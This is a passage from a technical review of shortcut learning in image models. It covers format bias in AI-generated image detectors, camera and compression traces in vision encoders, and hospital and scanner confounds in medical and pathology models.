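They checked the ATS on three versions of one classifier, each trained on 800 photographs and 800 matching fakes. The ATS was 0.053 when both classes of training images were randomly compressed, 1.059 when only the photographs were compressed, and 0.876 when only the fakes were.

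ATS can be high without any bias in the training data. The measure is based on the assumption that a detector's score moves towards 0.5 when it has no evidence, but a detector might instead look for generator traces and classify everything else as real. Compression would then lower the scores of fakes without changing those of photographs. The change for photographs is therefore more informative, for the same reason as in the FFHQ test. It was −0.489 in the classifier trained on compressed photographs, and the loss of generator traces cannot explain that change.

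None of the six published detectors was unbiased under all the changes tested, which also included rotation and conversion to greyscale. Accuracy alone could hide this bias. For example, compression pushed the scores of one detector, AIDE, towards "real", but its accuracy and AUC rose on one pair of datasets.

### Matched pictures and swapped formats

Pairing each training photograph with a generated copy is a more thorough remedy than recompression. Passing the photograph through a generator's autoencoder produces a copy with the same scene and size, plus the traces of the generator's last stage. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, found that these copies still contain more fine detail than the photographs, possibly because JPEG compression had removed this detail from the photographs and the autoencoder filled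 it in again.

An existing detector recognised 93% of the twins, and far fewer after Chen and colleagues removed some of the highest frequencies. They take this drop as evidence of a shortcut, but those frequencies may also contain genuine generator traces, so the test is ambiguous in the same way as compressing fakes. Their method, Dual Data Alignment (DDA), copies the photograph's highest frequencies into the twin and then blends the two images in random proportions. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) argues that twins made with one kind of reconstruction cover too few of the traces that other generators leave.

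Chen and colleagues also made new test sets. One of them, DDA-COCO, contains photographs and their closely matched twins. An older detector, NPR, correctly classified only 28% of the twins and 55% of the photographs. Another set, EvalGEN, contains pictures from newer generators but no photographs, so a detector that labelled every image as generated would get a perfect score.

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of how file format affects detectors. They took 150 photographs and 150 fakes from each of their 24 test sets and made four versions of every picture: unprocessed, JPEG, WebP (another compressed format), and a simulation of three reposts on social media. Combining each version of the photographs with each version of the fakes gives 16 pairings. The format gap is the average change in AUC when the photographs and fakes swap versions. Ordinary robustness tests miss the effect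 of a format difference between them because they compress both equally.

| Detector | Generated pictures used in training | Mean AUC | Format gap | Worst pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | ProGAN | 0.486 | 0.357 | 0.132 |
| GAPL | GenImage, ProGAN and others | 0.776 | 0.264 | 0.457 |
| B-Free | Reconstructed and partly repainted photographs | 0.804 | 0.076 | 0.709 |
| DDA | Reconstructed photographs | 0.841 | 0.069 | 0.757 |
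| SimplicityPrevails | GenImage | 0.921 | 0.030 | 0.886 |
| CuRe | GenImage | 0.919 | 0.006 | 0.911 |
| AEROBLADE | None | 0.665 | 0.146 | 0.489 |
| SaySee | None | 0.972 | 0.025 | 0.946 |

Eight of the ten trained detectors had a gap of at least 0.057. Lost evidence can cause part of a gap, but it would only pull the AUC towards 0.5. In NPR's worst pairing, the AUC was 0.132, so NPR usually rated the photographs as more likely to be generated than the fakes.

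A biased training set does not fully determine the size of the gap. CuRe and SimplicityPrevails were trained on GenImage but have small gaps, while AEROBLADE has a large gap even though it was not trained on any labelled fakes.

Detection also depends on whether pictures are cropped or resized. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two large vision models on GenImage's Stable Diffusion pictures. Given crops at the original resolution, the models detected only 1.2% and 7.8% of generated JPEGs in the test sets. Given whole pictures shrunk to 448 × 448 pixels, they detected 51.9% and 39.8%. Xu and colleagues conclude that resizing destroys compression traces, but "weakens" would be more accurate, because the GenImage detectors still responded to compression at 224 pixels.

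They then compressed the generated training pictures with the JPEG settings of randomly chosen photographs. For the models trained on crops, this reduced the format gap only from 0.446 to 0.352 and from 0.333 to 0.222.

Xu and colleagues' own detector, SaySee, corrects its scores for the effect of file format. It scores a picture by whether the picture's representation lies closer to descriptions of generated images or of real ones. To measure how format shifts this score, Xu and colleagues saved the same photographs in 133 combinations of size and compression. SaySee estimates from a picture's representation which combinations it resembles and subtracts the corresponding shift. This raised the AUC in the worst pairing from 0.900 to 0.946. The correction assumes that compression shifts the scores of photographs and fakes equally, but WebP raised photographs' scores and hardly changed fakes'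 scores. Subtracting the photographs' shift therefore makes WebP fakes look more real than they should.

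## What general-purpose vision encoders retain about cameras and compression

Developers often build image systems on a general-purpose vision encoder that another group trained on millions or billions of pictures. They freeze the encoder and train only a small classifier or search tool on its representations. If those representations reflect the camera or the compression as well as the subject, every system built on the encoder receives that information. Ramos and colleagues tested 47 encoders for such traces in 2025. Stojnić and colleagues, five of the same six researchers, looked for the cause in 2026.

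The 47 encoders fall into three groups:

- 24 vision-language encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, learned to match pictures with their captions.
- 11 supervised encoders learned to predict the category labels of ImageNet.
- 12 self-supervised encoders, including DINO and DINOv2, learned without labels or captions. Their training rewards similar representations for differently altered copies of one picture.

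### Reading traces from frozen encoders

Ramos and colleagues processed pictures from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, using one of several settings chosen at random for each picture. They then trained a linear probe to predict the setting from the frozen encoder's representation. Because the settings were random, the probe could not infer them from the subject of a picture.

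| Trace | Settings | Guessing | Best vision-language encoders on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75, 85 or 95, each with full or reduced colour resolution | 16.7% | Over 80% |
| Sharpening | None or two strengths | 33.3% | Over 80% |
| Resizing | Original size, half or double | 33.3% | Over 80% |
| Interpolation | Four methods of computing new pixels | 25% | Well above guessing |

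These changes are mild. Quality 75 is common on the web, and the pictures had already gone through other processing before the experiment. Sharpening used the formula S = αI + (1 − α)·B, where I is the picture and B is a blurred copy. This adds the difference I − B to the picture once when α = 2 and three times when α = 4.

Vision-language encoders retained the most information about how images were processed, and self-supervised encoders generally retained the least. Among supervised encoders, those based on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, retained almost as much as the vision-language encoders, while most of the others retained less.

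Camera settings are harder to test, because researchers can't assign them at random after a picture is taken. Ramos and colleagues therefore built FlickrExif, a collection of Flickr photographs with Exif data. They downloaded 2,000 to 4,000 pictures for each month from January 2000 to August 2024, with at most ten per user per month. The probes had to predict the manufacturer (nine options), camera model (88), exposure time, aperture, ISO, focal length, or whether the camera was a smartphone. No photographer appeared in both the training and test pictures, so a probe could not succeed by recognising one person's habits.

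The subject of a photograph can still reveal the camera setting. Ramos and colleagues give the example of night photographs, which people often take at a high ISO, so a probe might predict the ISO from the night scene rather than from the noise. They therefore masked the central 90% of every picture, leaving only a narrow border. This reduced the encoders' accuracy at recognising ImageNet categories almost to chance.

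The supervised ConvNeXt encoders and most vision-language encoders retained camera information when part of each image was masked, but SigLIP did not. A probe on most of the vision-language encoders could tell smartphones from other cameras more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes did better when more of the image was visible, which suggests that the subject helps to predict the settings.

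Self-supervised encoders retain some information about the camera. Ramos and colleagues also used ImageNet-ES, which contains ImageNet pictures rephotographed under different camera settings. The aperture, ISO and shutter speed could be predicted well above chance from the outputs of encoders in all three groups. But the ISO values ranged from 200 to 12,800, compared with 50 to 3,200 in FlickrExif, so many of the differences were probably visible.

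### When only the wrong classes share the compression

A successful probe shows that an encoder's representations contain a trace. To find out whether the trace also affects recognition, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the labelled pictures whose representations are most similar to that of a test picture and chooses the most common class among them. On ImageNet, they used the ten nearest pictures.

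The experiment used the same pictures in three cases and changed only their compression. In the baseline, the test picture and all labelled pictures had the same JPEG setting. In the favourable case, labelled pictures of the right class shared the test picture's setting, and those of all other classes had a different one. In the unfavourable case, only labelled pictures of the wrong classes shared the test picture's setting. An encoder that ignored compression would be equally accurate in all three cases.

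Ramos and colleagues give an example from a vision-language ConvNeXt, one of the most sensitive encoders. Four of the ten nearest pictures belonged to the right class in the baseline, eight in the favourable case and two in the unfavourable one. Across whole test sets, JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the interpolation method hardly mattered. Vision-language encoders were again the most sensitive and self-supervised encoders the least.

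Stojnić and colleagues summarise the effect as the gap between two accuracies:

Δ = |A(right class shares the setting) − A(wrong classes share the setting)|

For a ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, the gap was 2.7 percentage points for JPEG compression and 4.2 for resizing. So a fairly typical supervised network uses these traces, but only slightly.

Ordinary robustness tests would miss most of this. Accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline when every labelled picture had a different setting from the test picture, or when the settings were random. A mismatch does little harm if it affects all classes equally. Xu and colleagues found the same with detectors of generated images. Swapping the formats of photographs and fakes exposed a weakness that compressing both did not.

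The unfavourable case is extreme, since Ramos and colleagues prepared a separate labelled collection for every test picture. In a real collection, only some pictures would be in that position. This could happen, for example, if a picture came from one website and most examples of its class came from another.

### One scene, two cameras

To study camera traces, Ramos and colleagues made PairCams, a set of 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. All the photographs were taken with automatic settings and no flash.

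The task was to take one picture of a pair, the query, and find the other among unrelated pictures. In one version, the unrelated pictures came from the same type of camera as the query. In the other, they came from the same type as the correct answer. If camera type had no influence, both versions would be equally easy.

Every encoder did worse when the unrelated pictures shared the query's camera type. One encoder that otherwise found the right picture almost every time found it less than 85% of the time under this condition. Vision-language encoders lost the most accuracy, while the ResNet50 that Stojnić and colleagues tested lost 3.5 points.

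PairCams controls the scene much better than FlickrExif does, but it does not isolate an invisible trace. Phones and older cameras also differ in colour, contrast, sharpness and how much of the scene is in focus, and a person might notice some of these differences. The result therefore shows that the type of camera influences the search, but not which property of the pictures is responsible.

### Why encoders might learn traces

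Stojnić and colleagues argue that encoders learn these traces as shortcuts, because the traces go together with certain subjects in the training data. The argument needs three premises:

1. Ordinary training sets link traces to content.
2. A stronger link makes a network more sensitive to the traces.
3. The links in ordinary training sets are strong enough to produce the sensitivity of released encoders.

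To measure the links, they used Cramér's V, a number from 0 (no association between two sets of categories) to 1 (one category completely determines the other). It starts from a table that counts how often each class occurs with each setting. If O is the count in a cell and E the count to be expected if class and setting were unrelated, then:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √(χ² / (n · m))

Here n is the number of pictures, and m is one less than the smaller of the number of classes and the number of settings. In the earlier example, two clinics had 1,000 patients each, with 800 sick at one and 200 at the other. E is 500 in every cell, and each observed count differs from it by 300, so χ² = 720 and V = √(720/2,000) = 0.6.

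JPEG settings were weakly linked to classes, with a V of 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,800. In the clinic example, a V of 0.047 would mean about 524 sick patients at one clinic and 476 at the other.

Chance may also account for part of each value. Even if compression and class were unrelated, small accidental differences between classes would keep V above zero, at roughly √(k/n) for k classes and n pictures when there are fewer settings than classes. This is about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.28 million pictures, and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million. If the published values do not already correct for this, the correction would lower them to about 0.04 for ImageNet-1k and 0.05 for ImageNet-21k, so ImageNet-21k would still have the stronger link.

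Stojnić and colleagues then compared four types of released encoders that other groups had trained on one or the other version of ImageNet. The encoders trained on ImageNet-21k consistently encoded more about processing and cameras, and these traces interfered more with recognition. This fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because ImageNet-21k also has about ten times as many pictures and much finer categories, which may require a network to preserve more fine detail. Training methods also differed slightly, as the researchers acknowledge.

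### Tying compression to class

The controlled experiments avoid these problems by changing the link while keeping the pictures, classes and training method the same. Stojnić and colleagues combined 11 JPEG quality levels between 75 and 95 with two levels of colour resolution to make 22 settings, then randomly assigned one to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each training picture received its class's setting with probability p, and otherwise a random one. Compression therefore carries no information about the class at p = 0, and as much as 22 settings allow at p = 100%. V is roughly equal to p.

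About 45 classes share each compression setting, so the setting can narrow down the options but cannot identify the class by itself. The network still has to recognise something in the picture.

They trained a ResNet50 on each of seven versions, with these results:

- **Encoding rose.** At p = 0, a probe could name the JPEG setting only slightly more often than by guessing, and its accuracy increased as the link became stronger. Probes for resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture improved too, although none of these had been tied to the classes.
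- **Interference rose.** The gap between the favourable and unfavourable compression cases widened.
- **Recognition of ordinary pictures fell**, though only when the link was strong. Weak links caused no noticeable loss.
- **Recognition of matching test pictures rose.** When Stojnić and colleagues compressed the test pictures with the same link between class and setting as in training, accuracy increased with the strength of the link.

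The last two results are the clearest sign of a shortcut, because the same network did better where the link held and worse where it was absent. Two vision transformers of different sizes responded in the same way as the ResNet50, and so did networks trained on pictures whose size, rather than compression, depended on the class. In another variation, only some classes had their own setting, but every picture in those classes received it. This seemed to have a stronger effect than giving every class its own setting but applying it to only some of the pictures.

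When the label is linked to one known property, such as compression, a network can become more sensitive to other properties that have no link with the label. This matters for anyone checking a dataset. Stojnić and colleagues also found that measures that reduced sensitivity to JPEG compression reduced sensitivity to other traces.

Probes inside the ResNet50 suggest how a link between compression and class changes what the network learns. Whatever the training data, accuracy at detecting JPEG compression rose up to the third of the network's five blocks of layers. It then dropped in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, so the deeper layers discarded some of the information, but kept rising up to the last block in the network trained with a strong link. Resizing followed the same pattern, although only compression depended on the class.

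Stojnić and colleagues plotted the representations of pictures from two classes, each compressed in two ways. With a complete link (p = 100%), the pictures separated by compression, and the classes were almost completely mixed.

### Camera settings in captioned web images

Camera settings can't be reassigned like JPEG settings, so for these Stojnić and colleagues changed which pictures went into the training set. They started from the 40 million captioned web images with Exif tags and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Each combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and ISO counted as one camera label. From these images they made three training sets of 6.4 million each:

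| Training set | How they chose the images | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger link | For each camera label, only its 40 most frequent topics | 0.396 |
| Natural link | At random | 0.255 |
| Weaker link | For each camera label, equal numbers from each topic | 0.166 |

Networks were trained on each set to match images with captions, as CLIP does. The stronger link increased interference from the camera, while the weaker link tended to reduce it. The probe results for the stronger link were inconclusive. The networks recognized content best after training on the weaker link and worst after training on the stronger one. The effects on interference and recognition were consistent across three types of network.

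This experiment is closer to real training than the one with JPEG settings, because one set has the link that occurs on the web and another reduces it. It is also less tightly controlled, because the three sets contain different images and restricting each camera label to 40 topics may make a set less varied in other ways. Some of the loss in recognition could therefore come from the choice of images, although this is less of a concern because topic proportions were broadly similar in all three sets.

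The V values for camera and JPEG settings are not directly comparable, because the camera labels combine four properties, the images come from a different source, and V depends on the number of categories. The natural V of 0.255 therefore does not mean that camera settings are five times as closely tied to content as JPEG settings.

### How much correlations explain

There is good evidence for the first two premises, that training sets link traces to content and that strengthening this link makes networks more sensitive to the traces. It is still unclear whether the links that occur naturally in training sets are strong enough to account for what Ramos and colleagues found in released encoders.

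For JPEG compression, this is uncertain. The natural V in ImageNet-1k is less than half of what the experiment imposes at p = 10%, and links about that weak did not noticeably affect recognition. But the network trained on ordinary ImageNet encoded more about compression than the one trained at p = 0 and less than those trained at 20% or above, which is roughly what a weak natural link should produce. Stojnić and colleagues take the difference from p = 0 as confirmation that the natural link has an effect.

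But the training pictures for p = 0 also vary more in compression than ordinary ImageNet. Random recompression shows the network every class at 22 different settings, which may teach it to ignore compression. Most ordinary ImageNet photographs have the same JPEG quality, 96, so training on them does little to teach this. The higher sensitivity could therefore come from the lack of variety as well as from the link. Training on pictures that all have the same JPEG setting would help to separate the two.

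The training method also affects what an encoder retains. Self-supervised encoders, which retained the least, are trained on heavily altered images. To test whether such alterations reduce retention, Ramos and colleagues trained a vision-language encoder on 15 million captioned images, once in the usual way and once with random colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale. The alterations greatly reduced both the encoding of processing traces and their effect on recognition. They reduced the encoding of camera settings less, and less consistently.

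This is compatible with the shortcut explanation, since a network cannot rely on a trace that the training pictures no longer reliably contain. But it also means that differences between released encoders need not come from their data. The supervised ConvNeXt and ViT encoders in the comparison all learned from ImageNet-21k, yet the ConvNeXt encoders retained much more information about these traces. They received pictures of 384 × 384 pixels, which may have preserved more fine detail than the 224 × 224 pictures given to the ViT encoders.

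SigLIP encodes less about JPEG compression than other vision-language encoders, even though its training did not use heavy alterations, so it does not fit the explanation based on alterations. Its training images are not public, so outsiders can't check whether they contain weaker links.

Self-supervised encoders have no labels or captions for a trace to predict, but Stojnić and colleagues suggest that a trace can still help such an encoder recognise that two altered copies come from the same picture. Chromatic aberration similarly helped the network of Doersch and colleagues by revealing where in the photograph a patch came from. An encoder can therefore become sensitive to traces even without a link between them and the subject, although such a link is probably important for vision-language encoders.

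### Networks trained on generated pictures

No camera takes the pictures that an image generator makes, and a developer can save them all in the same way. To test whether training on such pictures solves the problem, Stojnić and colleagues used Stable Diffusion pictures of the ImageNet classes, which they compressed with a single high-quality JPEG setting. The table compares the results with those of a ResNet50 trained on the original photographs.

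| Measure | Guessing, or no effect | Trained on photographs | Trained on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe names the JPEG setting | 16.7% | 37.3% | 29.9% |
| Probe names the resizing | 33.3% | 63.4% | 61.6% |
| Interference from JPEG compression | 0 | 2.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Interference from resizing | 0 | 4.2 points | 6.1 points |

Sensitivity to compression was somewhat lower, but resizing interfered more than before. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator learned to reproduce traces along with the subjects they usually accompany. This is plausible, since Corvi and colleagues found that some generators copy the JPEG grid of their training photographs.

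Another possible explanation is uniform compression. As with ordinary ImageNet, the training images varied so little in compression that training did not push the network to ignore it. The experiment measured the trained network, not the generated pictures, so it does not show whether their traces differ from class to class. Either way, replacing photographs with generated pictures and saving them uniformly did not make the network insensitive to compression.

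### Does sensitivity help to detect generated images?

Simple classifiers on frozen CLIP representations are good at detecting generated images. Two research teams suspected that this ability comes from the same source as CLIP's sensitivity to cameras and compression, because detecting generated images requires fine detail that isn't necessary for recognising objects.

Stojnić and colleagues tested this with their ResNet50 networks on 19 sets of generated images, labelling each picture real or generated according to its single nearest neighbour. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet averaged 57.3% accuracy, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The networks trained with compression tied to class at p = 50% and p = 100% did noticeably better overall, but the benefit varied between sets. On one set, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 64.7% and 61.3% respectively, while on pictures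 from DALL·E all three networks scored between 57.4% and 57.5%.

These networks differed only in how closely compression followed the class, so the experiment supports a causal effect. It does not show that the same effect explains much stronger detectors, and Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) present evidence against that explanation in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*. They trained linear classifiers on several frozen encoders, using photographs and Stable Diffusion pictures from a version of GenImage designed to avoid the format and size biases. They tested the classifiers on ten generators, nine of which were not in the training data. The average AUC was 0.849 with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and 0.988 with the largest version of DINOv3, a self-supervised encoder.

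If sensitivity to traces were the main reason for success, the order would probably have been reversed, because earlier DINO encoders were among the least sensitive that Ramos and colleagues tested. The comparison is imperfect, since neither study measured DINOv3's sensitivity to camera traces and its largest version has seven billion parameters. Size clearly helped, as smaller DINOv3 transformers scored lower, at 0.896 and 0.941, but even the smallest of these did better than OpenCLIP.

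The DINOv3 detector also remained fairly accurate after resizing and after JPEG compression at quality 55, which would remove much of the finest detail. To see what it responded to, Cozzolino and colleagues partly turned real photographs into noise with a diffusion model, then used the model to restore them. The restored pictures showed the same content, but the detector increasingly rated them as generated as the process went further. When the researchers swapped coarse and fine detail between the originals and the restored copies, the coarse and medium detail affected the detector's ratings most.

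Traces of compression and sharpening are strongest in fine detail. A network that retains these traces can therefore gain some ability to detect generated images, as the ResNet50 networks did. But the best detectors seem to rely mainly on differences that remain after compression and resizing.

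## Hospital, scanner and disease in medical images

In medical images, the link between equipment and diagnosis can be very strong. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, give the example of a cancer hospital, which sees more cancer than a community hospital. Each hospital also has its own scanners and protocols, which give its images a distinctive style. Equipment can also vary with severity. Staff take portable X-ray machines to patients who are too ill to travel to the radiology department, while a screening programme mostly examines healthy people. Recognising the equipment therefore gives a network real information about how likely a patient is to be ill, at least at the hospitals that supplied its training data.

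### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested how well X-ray networks transfer between hospitals. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH ones and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. The Mount Sinai and NIH data together give a Cramér's V of about 0.49 between hospital and diagnosis, somewhat below the value for the two imaginary clinics.

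Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines on inpatient wards, while all the Indiana ones came from outpatients. The labels also differed, because the program that extracted them from the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. The difference between the hospitals was therefore partly real and partly due to labelling.

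Zech and colleagues shrank the X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels and trained the same type of network on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

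The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test, but within each hospital it did no better than a network trained on that hospital alone. Ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients also raises the AUC on the combined test. A rule that did only this, without using the X-ray, had an AUC of 0.861.

Combining the hospitals' images did not make the network worse in Indiana, where its AUC was the highest of the three. The differences there are uncertain because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia. These results show that the combined test greatly overstated the network's ability, but not that the hospital shortcut did harm.

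To test that more directly in a second experiment, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
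| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better at the two training hospitals as the link between hospital and disease grew stronger. Training on any of the four unequal sets gave a lower AUC in Indiana than training on the balanced set. The size of that drop is uncertain because there were so few Indiana cases, but the rise at the training hospitals is clear.

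Another network, trained to identify the hospital system, correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. It relied strongly on the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient, but other parts of the image also indicated the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions each indicated the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The network's response in one region also depends on the surrounding pixels, so the 36 regions are not independent evidence. Zech and colleagues suggest differences in acquisition, processing or compression as possible causes, but did not test them separately.

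Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network identified whether portable Mount Sinai X-rays came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the hospital's archive stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

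### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so an image's source determined its label. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most of these studies took their negative images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. A network could do well on such data by distinguishing children from adults.

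DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this kind of training set by combining 408 COVID-positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites with negative ones from the NIH. The resulting networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

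Networks trained on the Valencia images, which included both positive and negative cases, also did badly on images from elsewhere. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two groups dated from different periods. Simpler networks failed in the same way. The failure persisted when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so infections invisible on the X-ray do not explain it.

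To test what the networks relied on, the researchers swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided those for the positive image by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Since the lungs stayed the same, this is direct evidence that the networks relied on the markers. However, the figures come from only one pair of images. The markers are also visible to anyone, so the test does not show how much the networks relied on fainter traces of the scanner.

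Testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front, equally well in images from new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 at both hospitals, a detector can use it and still pass the test. Many medical models aren't tested at another hospital at all. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images, and could confirm independent external validation in only 173 of them.

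### Should a model ignore the source?

Networks can identify the hospital from an image, and they use it if it predicts the diagnosis in the training data. They then make errors in places where the relationship between hospital and diagnosis is different. The argument for removing source information is that this would prevent such errors and lose nothing useful for diagnosis, because the hospital's equipment has nothing to do with what is wrong with the patient.

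There is good evidence that networks identify the hospital and use it. The other two premises are only sometimes true.

Many hospitals use portable X-ray machines for their sickest patients, so a network that recognises these machines may transfer well to other hospitals. Zech and colleagues argue that such a network would still have limited clinical value, because a doctor who orders a portable X-ray already knows that the patient is too ill to be moved.

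Traces can also come from the disease itself. Lin and colleagues mention that patients with Parkinson's disease can cause motion artefacts in MRI scans because of tremor, and that patients with dementia can do so because some cannot follow instructions to lie still. A method that evened out differences in sharpness between hospitals might therefore also remove signs of disease.

Removing information about the hospital also removes some information about the disease whenever the disease is more common at one hospital than another. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, with pneumonia at the rates given above. Mount Sinai contributes 34.2/(34.2 + 1.2), or about 97%, of the pneumonia cases. Anything that identifies pneumonia therefore also helps to identify the hospital, and a representation with no information about the hospital cannot fully identify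 pneumonia. In the COVID-19 datasets, where source and diagnosis coincide, such a representation would contain no information about the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues therefore rule out methods that train a network to ignore the source of such data.

Researchers can avoid much of this loss by requiring only that the representation not reveal the hospital among patients with the same diagnosis. This works only if every hospital contributes patients both with and without the disease, and it can still remove useful information if one hospital's pneumonia patients are sicker than another's.

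Source information can therefore be a valid predictor of disease, but it is a poor basis for a model meant to find disease in the image and work at many hospitals. A hospital that wants predictions to reflect its own disease rate can enter that rate separately and update it when it changes.

### Counting neighbours in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which a laboratory stains and usually scans at high resolution. Pathology foundation models are general-purpose encoders trained on many of these scans. Laboratories differ in their dyes, staining procedures and scanners, so the encoders may group tissue by medical centre as well as by disease.

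de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the robustness index to compare the two influences. For each image patch, they find the k patches with the most similar representations and count the matches:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts are totals over all patches, and k is 50. For example, if k were 5, a breast cancer patch from centre A might have two breast cancer neighbours from centre A, two colon cancer neighbours from centre A, and one breast cancer neighbour from centre B. Three neighbours have the same cancer type as the patch and four come from the same centre, so R = 3/4 = 0.75.

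The study used 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five centres. Of ten encoders, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Even an encoder that retained nothing useful would score about 1, because two random patches in this collection have the same cancer type about 21% of the time and come from the same centre equally often. The index therefore needs to be read together with the encoder's accuracy.

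De Jong and colleagues also found that a nearest-neighbour classifier often made errors because it matched patches by centre instead of by cancer. They tested it on breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied images. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of the neighbours that caused wrong answers would have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. The share was higher for every encoder, and for the closest such neighbours in Phikon-v2 it was more than 95%.

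A later benchmark, PathoROB, contains 28 biological classes from 34 centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). It uses a different version of the index, which ignores neighbours that match in both respects or in neither:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same biological class but a different centre, and OS is the number with a different class but the same centre. In the example above, SO is 1 and OS is 2, so RI is 1/3. This index runs from 0 to 1, and the two influences are equal at 0.5. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) report in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* that 20 encoders scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on PathoROB. These scores are not comparable with the 1.2 for Virchow2, which comes from the older formula.

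An average can hide patches for which the centre dominates. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, therefore give every patch its own score. They measure the average distance to its five nearest SO patches, d(SO), and to its five nearest OS patches, d(OS):

margin = (d(OS) − d(SO)) / (d(OS) + d(SO))

If the distances are 0.3 to the OS patches and 0.2 to the SO patches, the margin is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. A negative margin means that patches from the same centre are closer than patches with the same biology.

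On Camelyon, a collection of tumour and normal tissue, the median margins of 20 pathology encoders ranged from −0.44 to 0.20. The share of patches with a margin of zero or below ranged from 9.2% for GenBio-PathFM to 99.3% for Hibou-L. Virchow2 and CONCH both had a median of 0.20, but their shares of such patches were 12.9% and 22.5%. DINOv2, which was trained on everyday images, had a higher median than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, so specialised training does not guarantee robustness.

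Grisi and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on data with an increasingly strong link between centre and diagnosis. Encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations across three datasets of 0.88 to 0.93 for centres in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 for new ones. On Camelyon, a simple classifier was also less accurate at identifying the centre from encoders with higher margins (rank correlation −0.94). How strongly an encoder encoded the centre was therefore a good guide to how prone it was to shortcuts.

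Ebbert and Della Corte found an exception at the level of individual slides. They tested how well seven encoders distinguished grades of prostate cancer on slides left out of the classifier's training. HistoEncoder, which was trained on prostate tissue, was the most accurate, at 59.7%, although its representations revealed the slide most clearly. Virchow2's representations revealed the slide less clearly, but its accuracy was only 47.2%. The test shows that an encoder can retain a lot of information about the source and still be the best choice for a task. It does not contradict the results for centres, because it used nine slides from nine patients at one hospital, and slides differ in biology as well as in processing.

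### Separating stain from scanner

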